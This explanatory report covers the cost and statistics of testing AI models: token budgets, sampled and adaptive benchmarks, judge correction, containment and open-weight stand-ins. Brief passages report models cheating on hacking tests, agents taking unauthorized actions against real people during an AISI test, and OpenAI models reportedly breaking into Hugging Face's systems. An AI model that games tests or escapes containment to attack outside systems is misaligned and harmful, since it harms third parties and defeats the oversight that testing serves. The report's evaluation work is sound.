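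On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

Models differed widely around the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. Some of the gains also depend on counting a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, although a real user may not know which answer to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 when they weren't. The 15.5-point gain is a fair guide to tasks like hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it is less informative about tasks like answering a doctor's question.

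Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A tester who keeps the same small budget year after year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. But on four of the six benchmarks where the study compared token use, newer models used fewer output tokens than older models on the tasks they could solve.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a later test, supports the same conclusion. It tested nine models on 341 problems in advanced mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 281, more than any other model, and led at every budget above about 410,000 tokens per problem.

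### What a cheap test can prove

A run that succeeds within 1 million tokens would also have succeeded under a limit of 10 million. Raising the limit therefore can't lower the share of tasks that a model solves at some point in its run. A score at a small budget is a minimum for the score at any larger budget, but it doesn't show how much higher that score could be.

This makes a success easier to interpret than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when a system completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or been unlucky. McFadyen and colleagues call scores that a tight budget holds down "budget-censored lower bounds."

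Suppose a national cybersecurity agency wants to know whether a new model can break into a copy of a local bank's network. The agency allows 30 million tokens per run, which cost up to $168 at the Opus price. If the model gets in on the first attempt, the agency knows it can break in and can warn the banks, having spent at most $168.

If the model fails five times in a row, the agency learns much less, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would do the same in about one case out of 20. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the agency would need about 300 runs without a success, which could cost up to $50,000 for this one task. Even that result would apply only to runs of 30 million tokens with the same tools and instructions, and a criminal group might use more tokens or better tools.

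Access to tools can affect a model's test score more than the number of tokens it uses. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 230 of their problems in a single request, with no way to test its work or revise its answer, and it solved 6. With tools, repeated attempts and a budget of up to $200 a problem, the same model solved 163. A tester who could afford only the first method would have reported a success rate of 2.6% for a model that could reach 70.9%.

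A model may still be able to do better after its score stops rising with longer runs. On the medical conversations, longer runs added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, the share of conversations in which at least one answer reached a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. Ten short runs did better than one long run once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, which is few enough that even a tester with little money could have found this out. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, graded the answers, and someone would still have to pick the best of the ten.

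A success proves an ability only if it is genuine, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model may also have seen the answer in training, or an automated judge may have accepted a wrong answer. Checking a handful of successes by hand takes little effort, but no amount of checking can make a failure under a small budget prove that a model is safe. The 2024 paper adds that an ability shown in one setting may not carry over to another, so breaking into a copy of one bank's network doesn't prove that a model could break into every bank's network.

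For purchases, the asymmetry mostly disappears, because a health ministry only needs to know how well the model answers nurses with the settings and budget that the clinics will use. If the model fails in that test, the ministry has a good reason not to buy it, even if the model would do better with a thousand times as many tokens. Tests that use little computing can therefore support a warning or a decision to buy or refuse, but not a promise that a model is harmless.

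The problem also affects countries that rely on other people's tests. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on their five main benchmarks, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit. An official who reads a low score in such a source can't tell whether the model was weak or the tester set a low limit to save money.

Without any extra runs, a tester can record how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded, then plot the score at every budget up to the limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably raise the score. If it is flat, more tokens in the same set-up would probably add little, though other tools or methods might still raise it.

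### What testers have paid

The bill for AutoformBench is one of the largest that testers have published in detail. Each problem asks the model to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nine models tried each of the 341 problems once, with a limit of $200 per attempt. The 3,069 attempts cost $125,606, an average of $41 each, or about a fifth of the limit. Arnal and colleagues calculated the total from token counts and public prices.

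Evidence that a model can't do something costs more to collect than evidence that it can, and it is weaker. Failed runs took 61.8% of the money, averaging about $57 each, compared with $28 for successful runs. A successful run can stop as soon as the proof is complete, but a failing one continues until the model gives up or reaches its limit, and the software prompted models that gave up too early to keep working. The 59 problems that no model solved used up almost $30,000.

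In Srivastava's test, three open-weight models attempted each of 40 tasks five times, such as coding an invoice or preparing a payroll form. All 600 runs cost $5.14, or less than a cent each, which is nearly 5,000 times cheaper than the AutoformBench average. The cost was low because the models were cheap and the runs were short, at 13,000 to 51,000 tokens on average. The $57 for Claude Opus 4.8 is a projection from list prices, and Srivastava notes that a model that writes out long reasoning would cost more.

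The test was cheap, but with only 40 tasks, a score near 50% could be off by about 15 points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the three models. Adding tasks would reduce the error but raise the cost, unless the tester found a way to learn as much from fewer. Repeating each task was still worth the money because it showed how consistently a model succeeded. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 67% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all five runs on only 38% of the tasks. A ministry that wants to automate its payroll would care more about the second figure, and it could easily afford to measure it at these prices.

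The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al., 2025) falls between these two. Its 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

#### Why the bills have not fallen

The price of a token has generally fallen, but poor countries may not be able to afford to test the best models simply by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, but the cost of running the best model of the day on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 each year.

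The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of running a benchmark stays the same or rises, because the best models use so many more tokens. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a better score takes 100 times as much inference, the bill goes up tenfold. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed about the same or rose. For some models, one pass through the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. The evidence for programming is thin, with only 21 price points, and it doesn't rule out that the cost of a given score hardly fell.

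As a given level of AI ability becomes cheaper to use, it also becomes cheaper to test. This helps countries that buy models with last year's level of ability, but those that want to test each new leading model as it appears can't count on the same savings.

Many models now get almost everything right on routine hacking tests, so testers want harder ones, and creating these can cost more than the tokens used to run them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a version of a well-known hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Few poor countries could justify that expense, but they don't need unpublished flaws to test a chatbot that answers tax questions.

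### The cost of containment

Some tests also need an environment the model can't escape. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and the agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

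AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs. The institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and rethought how it designs tests and the environments they run in. Several of its teams worked on this with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By October 1 AISI could resume most of its testing, though more security work remained. One of the world's best-equipped institutes therefore lost about two months of its most sensitive testing to the incident, as well as the staff time.

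Developers have had the same trouble. A week before AISI's discovery, OpenAI (2026) announced a security incident during one of its own model tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Containment is largely a fixed cost, so small testers pay more per run. Suppose a secure environment costs $300,000 a year, much of it in salaries. An institute that makes 10,000 runs a year would pay $30 a run for it. One that makes 300 would pay $1,000 a run, about six times the price of the tokens for a 30-million-token run at the Opus rate. Neighboring countries could save a good deal by sharing one environment. They would save more on containment than on tokens, because each extra run still uses more tokens.

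Free software and guidance lower the cost somewhat. AISI has released a toolkit for confining agents during tests and parts of the engineering behind its own evaluations, and the Australian government's cybersecurity site has a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*. A small institute still needs people who can set up the software correctly and monitor the tests.

Many useful tests need little confinement. A quiz gives the model no tools, so it has no means of escape. Srivastava built imitations of 35 office programs, which log a request to move money but make no payment. Arnal and colleagues cut their agents' tools off from the internet, which did not harm their mathematics test. Hacking tests are harder to confine without making them less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and an agent without it may fail at tasks it could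 do outside the test.

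## Estimating a score from fewer tasks

A tester can cut most of these bills by running fewer tasks. This makes the score less certain, but the tester can calculate by how much, and some methods reach the same certainty with a small part of a benchmark.

### Random samples

The simplest method is to pick tasks at random and report the share that the model gets right. Suppose the model would get a share p of all such tasks right. The standard error, roughly the typical error from chance in a sample of n tasks, is then

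standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95 samples in 100 give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. This distance is the 95% margin.

| Tasks in the sample | Margin if the true score is 50% | Margin if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,400 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin of error. The size of the full benchmark matters much less, so a country can estimate a model's score on a 10,000-question benchmark without running every question.

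Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, used this method on the science subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They drew 200 questions at random from each of seven subjects, which cut the test from 6,696 questions to 1,400. They also sampled three other expensive benchmarks in their suite of ten. Together, these cuts reduced the suite from 29,604 questions to 15,567, and the cost of running it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from $3,600 to $1,500. Batch pricing, a discount for customers who can wait for their answers, brought the cost down to $730.

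Li and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 points for the sampled MMLU-Pro scores. That figure probably describes the average of many repeated samples, because the formula gives about 1.8 points for a single sample of 1,400 questions at a score of 86%. At their highest reasoning settings, OpenAI's o3 scored 86.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini 86.0%. A ministry couldn't tell from the sample which of the three is best, but few ministries would choose a product because it led by half a point.

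### Comparing two models

A ministry choosing between two products mainly wants to know which is better, and it can find out with fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 770. If the ministry treats these as two separate tests, the margin of error for the difference is 3.6 points, so A's 3-point lead could be luck.

Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which may happen to be easy or hard for both models. Only the questions on which the models differ can separate them. If A alone was right on 80 questions and B alone on 50, the margin for the difference is

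1.96 × √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

and A is probably better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical, since it needs no extra runs. It does require the record of each answer, and a ministry that has only two published averages can't use it.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions to write:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v ÷ d²

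Here d is the smallest lead the tester wants to detect, and v is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of size d. In Miller's example, v is 1/9, and a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point lead.

That example assumes the tester can see each model's exact probability of answering correctly. If the tester has only one answer per question from each model, random variation in the answers raises v to 4/9 under Miller's other assumptions. Detecting a 3-point lead then takes about 3,900 questions, while detecting a 10-point lead takes only about 350. A small test is therefore enough to reject a clearly worse product, but not to choose between close rivals.

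Asking each question several times reduces the effect of chance on a model's score. Miller calculates that if the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and further repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total. Doubling the number of questions instead would cut it by half. Repeats make most sense when good questions are scarcer than money for tokens, as they often are in a low-resource language.

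#### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one text or translate one question into several languages, and a model that fails one will often fail the rest. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure was 1.62. The 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one.

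A tester can estimate in advance how much precision a test loses by grouping related questions. If each group has m questions and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose a health ministry writes 500 questions, ten about each of 50 imaginary patients, and r is 0.3. The factor is 3.7, so the test is about as precise as one with 135 independent questions. At a score of 80%, its margin of error is 6.7 points instead of 3.5. One question about each of 150 patients would be slightly more precise and cost much less to run.

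### Choosing the most informative questions

Random sampling treats all questions alike, but a question that every model gets right can't help anyone tell the models apart. Item response theory, which exam designers have used for decades, estimates how much each question can reveal. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as θ passes b. Ambiguous or wrongly marked questions tend to have a low a, because strong models miss them about as often as weak ones. A tester estimates a and b from the answers of models that have already taken the whole benchmark.

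The information in a question is a² × P × (1 − P). It is highest, at a²/4, when the model has an even chance of being right. A question that the model has a 95% chance of getting right gives less than a fifth of that. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a few questions matched to the model's ability can replace many easy ones.

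An adaptive test uses this to choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose a question bank has one question at every quarter-point of difficulty, all with a = 2, and earlier models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Before the test, the best guess for a new model's ability is 0, with a standard error of 1. The tester always asks the unused question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

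| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | Wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Wrong | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Four questions have more than halved the standard error. Four very easy ones, at a difficulty of −2, would have left it at about 0.90 if the model got them all right. Each further question reduces the error by less, and reaching 0.2 would take at least 24 questions in total, even if the difficulty of each one exactly matched the model's ability. To get a benchmark score, the tester works out the model's chance of correctly answering each question it wasn't given, then averages these chances with the actual results.

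#### From tinyBenchmarks to adaptive tests

tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method, uses item response theory to estimate a language model's full score on a benchmark from a fixed set of about 100 questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made the selection of questions adaptive. They used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions on six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many stages of their training.

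One measure was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 100 questions, random sampling missed the true rank by 16.9 places on average, tinyBenchmarks by 9.8 and the adaptive test by 8.7. The adaptive test had a bigger advantage in stability. From one stage of training to the next, its scores fluctuated about a third as much as scores from random samples, while tinyBenchmarks scores fluctuated more than those from random samples.

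The adaptive test also avoided wrongly marked questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions included 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set of 100. But the six models were small by current standards and hadn't finished training, so the results may not fully apply to the products that governments buy.

Newer work has extended the method to safety tests, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the score, which is 97–99% fewer than the full test. However, the eight benchmarks did not all measure the same quality, so a tester can't assume that a model's result on one would hold on the others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a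 smaller reduction, at least 80%, and only for benchmarks where a short test can closely reproduce the full test's ranking of models.

These savings apply to averages. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 200, a ten-question test will probably miss it, although the test may estimate the model's overall refusal rate quite well.

Item response theory can also make a score look more precise than it is. It assumes that a model's answers to different questions are correlated only because they all depend on the model's ability. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* points out that real data break this assumption, so each added question contributes less information than the formula implies. As with grouped questions, the calculated standard error is then too small.

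#### The cost of getting started

Someone has to run many models on the full benchmark before anyone can build the short version. Researchers have already published models' answers for well-known English benchmarks, but a new test in Hausa or siSwati has none. Suppose a university writes 1,000 questions and runs 20 models on all of them to estimate how hard each question is, which takes 20,000 answers. If the adaptive test needs 50 questions, each later model has to answer 950 fewer, so it takes about 21 more models to make up for the initial 20,000 answers. A ministry that tests only three products a year should use a random sample of the questions instead.

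Two developments could make it easier to start. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the Rasch model, a simpler form of item response theory that has fewer numbers to estimate because it assumes every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores from the stored answers of earlier models, even when those models answered different questions. Several universities could then pool the partial results they already have.

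### Correcting an automated judge

For open-ended answers, the scarce resource may be the people who mark them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human marks to measure an automated judge's bias and remove it:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the small set)

Suppose the ministry with the Kiswahili clinic chatbot collects 5,200 answers. Nurses mark a random 200 and pass 157 of them, or 78.5%. The judge marks the same 200 and passes 172, or 86%, because it accepts 15 wrong answers. The judge passes 85% of the other 5,000 answers, which no nurse has seen. The corrected score is 85 + (78.5 − 86) = 77.5%.

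Its margin has two parts, one from the judge's average on the large set and one from the estimate of the judge's bias:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 5,000 + 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.8 points

The nurses' 200 marks alone would give a margin of 5.7 points. To reach 3.8 without the judge, the nurses would have to mark about 450 answers, so the judge saves them about 250.

The saving depends on having many answers that only the judge marks. If the ministry had 300 of them instead of 5,000, the margin would be 5.4 points, hardly better than with the nurses' marks alone. A version of the formula that gives the judge's verdicts less weight would reduce it to about 4.6. If the judge often disagrees with the nurses, the margin widens and the saving shrinks, but the corrected score stays unbiased.

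For this to work, the nurses must mark a random sample. If they check only the answers that look suspicious, they will find too many errors and the correction will be too large. They must also mark answers in the language of the test, since a judge may make different errors in Kiswahili than in English.

### When the new model is better than the old ones

Methods that predict a benchmark score from a few questions learn from older models' results. But governments often most want to test new models that are better than any before. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. They first split the models at random into old and new. Then they ran a harder test, in which the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the best 30%.

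The table shows the average error in points for five of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to old ones, 50 questions | New models stronger, 50 questions | New models stronger, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
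| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression looks for a pattern that links older models' results on the 50 questions to their full scores. It was more accurate than most of the more elaborate methods when the old and new models were similar. When the new models were stronger, its error grew almost fivefold, and using four times as many questions barely reduced it, because the pattern no longer held. The two methods from tinyBenchmarks, which use item response theory, got worse by much less but were still less accurate than a plain average.

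Only the last method beat the plain average in both cases. It works like prediction-powered inference, but with a forecast instead of a judge. It uses the older models' answers to forecast which questions the new model will get right, then corrects the forecast using the questions the new model has answered. If the forecast is poor, the correction removes the bias and the tester loses little accuracy. But the gain over the plain average was small for stronger models, at 0.6 points with 50 questions and almost nothing with 200. A plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50.

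Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling with twice the questions is more accurate even when old and new models are alike. Their averages don't support this, since 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points, while their best method gave 2.7 with only 50. Their harder split is also a tougher test than most real releases, where the previous month's best models are available for comparison. Still, a tester can't know in advance how much better a new model is, or tell from a method's estimate that the method has failed.

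Hofmann and colleagues describe a similar limit on adaptive tests. Questions that no earlier model got right all receive the same maximum difficulty estimate. A much stronger model quickly reaches those questions, which the test cannot rank by difficulty. The researchers recommend updating the estimates regularly, which again costs money.

An official can reduce the risk by adding a few dozen random questions to any short test. If the plain average on these differs from the predicted score by more than the margin of error, the prediction has probably failed. Another check is to compare several predictors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for 133 benchmarks and treats disagreement among the predictors as one sign that a prediction is unreliable.

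### Fewer agent tasks

Dropping a task saves the most in agent tests, but these tests have fewer tasks to drop. Their scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds and found that short tests preserve agents' rankings much better than their scores.

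With the best selection method for each benchmark, the short test explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the tester already had results from similar agents. This fell to 65% when the agent used a scaffold that was new to the tester. The accuracy of the rankings barely dropped, and even with new scaffolds the short test put about nine out of ten pairs of agents in the right order.

Any institute could apply Ndzomga's simple rule for choosing tasks, which is to keep only those that 30–70% of earlier agents completed. Under item response theory, these tasks are the most informative. The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. For the six with cost data, it would cut about $450 from the typical bill of about $720 for testing one agent.

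A ministry can use such a test to rank the bidders for a contract, but should not use it to check whether a product meets a minimum score, because the test leaves out the easiest and hardest tasks. The rule needs full results from five to ten agents at first, and from about 15 before it becomes stable. It failed on SciCode, a science programming benchmark, where only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. If agents become much more capable, the chosen tasks can become too easy, and the tester must then run the full benchmark again.

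Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, draw more information from each run. A language model summarizes how an agent approached a task, for example how it found the faulty code and whether it checked the repair. Their method compares these summaries with those of earlier agents and combines the result with item response theory. They tested it on the public records of 107 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, the comparison excluded all other agents built on the same model family. The table gives the average error in points.

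| Tasks run | Plain average | Item response theory, random tasks | Item response theory, adaptive tasks | With summaries, adaptive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Item response theory with one random task improves little on guessing the average score of the earlier agents, which requires running no tasks and would be off by 13.9 points. With five or 20 tasks, the saving is real. Johnson and Helm did not test the case in which most of Zhang's methods failed, because removing one family of agents still leaves equally strong agents from other companies in the comparison.

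A model provider could also ban a small institute's account. Johnson and Helm had planned to try other models as summarizers, but one provider banned their account and accused them of trying to copy its models' reasoning. Institutes that plan to process thousands of agent records should get the provider's permission first.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within each task by stopping an agent partway and predicting whether it would have succeeded. This could save the most on failed runs, which tend to cost more. But a tester checking whether an agent can do something dangerous can't safely stop a run just because it looks likely to fail.

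### What twenty failures can prove

The usual formula for the standard error fails when a model never succeeds. With no successes in 20 runs, it gives √(0 × 1 ÷ 20) = 0, as if the tester were certain that the model can't do the task.

The right calculation starts from the chance of such a result. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The tester looks for the highest rate at which this chance is still 5%:

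p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model that succeeds 14% of the time would therefore pass this test one time in 20. An attacker who used that model ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. When all n runs fail and n is large, the upper limit on the success rate is close to 3 ÷ n, so a model that fails 100 out of 100 runs could still have a success rate of about 3%.

The limit also assumes independent runs of one task under the same conditions. Suppose the 20 runs are five attempts at each of four hacking tasks, and the tester wants to know how many tasks of this kind the model can do. If the model always fails or always succeeds at each task, the tester has only four results, and the model might be able to do up to 53% of such tasks. The five attempts per task that McFadyen and colleagues made give a good average over 100 tasks but can't rule out a dangerous ability on any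 single task.

The methods that save money on other tests are little help in detecting dangerous new abilities, and some would make them harder to detect. Ndzomga's rule drops the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed, where a dangerous new ability would first appear. Item response theory can't distinguish between those tasks, and predictions based on older models will tend to be that the new model fails them too. A poor institute can use short tests to guide purchases and spend the money it saves on many full runs of a few hard tasks where even one success would justify a warning.

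## Testing with open models, human experts and existing records

Besides shortening a test, an institute can test an open-weight model that it hosts itself, have experts such as nurses or chemists question a model by hand, or study the records of tests that others have already paid for.

### What it takes to run an open model

To run an open-weight model, a tester needs AI chips with enough memory to hold all its parameters:

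memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), but they can round it to eight bits or about four to save space. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI stores most of them in 4.25 bits (0.53 bytes) each, so the model takes up about 62 gigabytes (GB), plus a little more for the parameters stored less compactly. The model fits on a single 80 GB card such as Nvidia's H100, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*. At 16 bits it would need 234 GB and at least three cards. It uses only 5.1 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation needed, but different tokens use different parameters, so all of them must be in memory.

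GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs a full server. Its 743 billion parameters take up 743 GB of memory at eight bits each. The server also needs memory for the text the model is working on, and *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a free program for running models, puts the minimum at 893 GB. Eight H200 cards with 141 GB each provide 1,128 GB, which is enough. The 16-bit version needs 1,786 GB, so it needs several servers. The newer GLM-5.3 has the same base model, according to SemiAnalysis, so it needs the same hardware.

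The best open models are now too large for such a server. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The parameters take up 1,400 GB even when each is stored in only four bits.

The table uses rental prices for November 28, 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Model | Cards | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
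|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 H100 | $2.95 | $71 |
| GLM-5.2 at eight bits | 8 H200 | $55 | $1,321 |
| Kimi K3 at four bits | 16 H200 | $110 | $2,642 |

A tester should ask for several quotes because rental prices vary. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Quotes for the H200 differ even more. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, a post for a hosting company, listed one version of the H200 at $3.62 an hour in October, about half the November price in the table.

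Renting a server can cost more than paying someone else to run the model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run of its simulated attack on a company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's list prices. A day's rent for the server would pay for 28 such runs. Renting a server makes more sense for a tester who wants to alter the model, keep patients' records inside the country or use the cards around the clock. However, a badly configured paid host can make a model look weaker than it is.

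### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

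The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

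Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. CAISI, as the American center was then called, compared GLM-5.2 with American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI also has an index of general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on another general index.

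| Source | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

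The gap also depends on the date and the benchmark used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had appeared in between. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

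AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of the year, one open model had come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The open model's weights came out in November, about five months after the closed model, and AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held." The gap may widen next year, since EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, until 2027.

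### Using an open model as a stand-in

For most purchases, a ministry should test the closed model itself rather than use an open model as a stand-in. If the closed model is already on sale, testing it costs only the price of the tokens, and Kimi's score in Kiswahili can't be used to predict Claude's.

An open model is more useful as a stand-in for a closed one when measuring dangerous abilities. In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and compared it with closed American models whose outer safeguards were switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those versions. If a closed model refuses to attack a test network, a tester with an ordinary account doesn't learn whether it could have succeeded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 attempted such an attack.

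The same test shows that a stand-in's failures can mislead. One part covered 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best closed models reached step 28.5. An institute that had tested only Kimi K3 might have told its banks that no model could yet write such attacks on Chrome, although several could.

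An open model's success is better evidence about closed models than its failure is. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Closed models had already completed it, the best in seven of ten. The best closed models have been ahead in all these comparisons, so they can probably do most, though perhaps not all, of the tasks an open model can.

Open models are also worth testing for their own sake, because criminals can download them and remove the safeguards. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 created working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A country's cybersecurity agency can repeat that kind of test without anyone's permission, and the result applies directly to the country's hospitals and banks.

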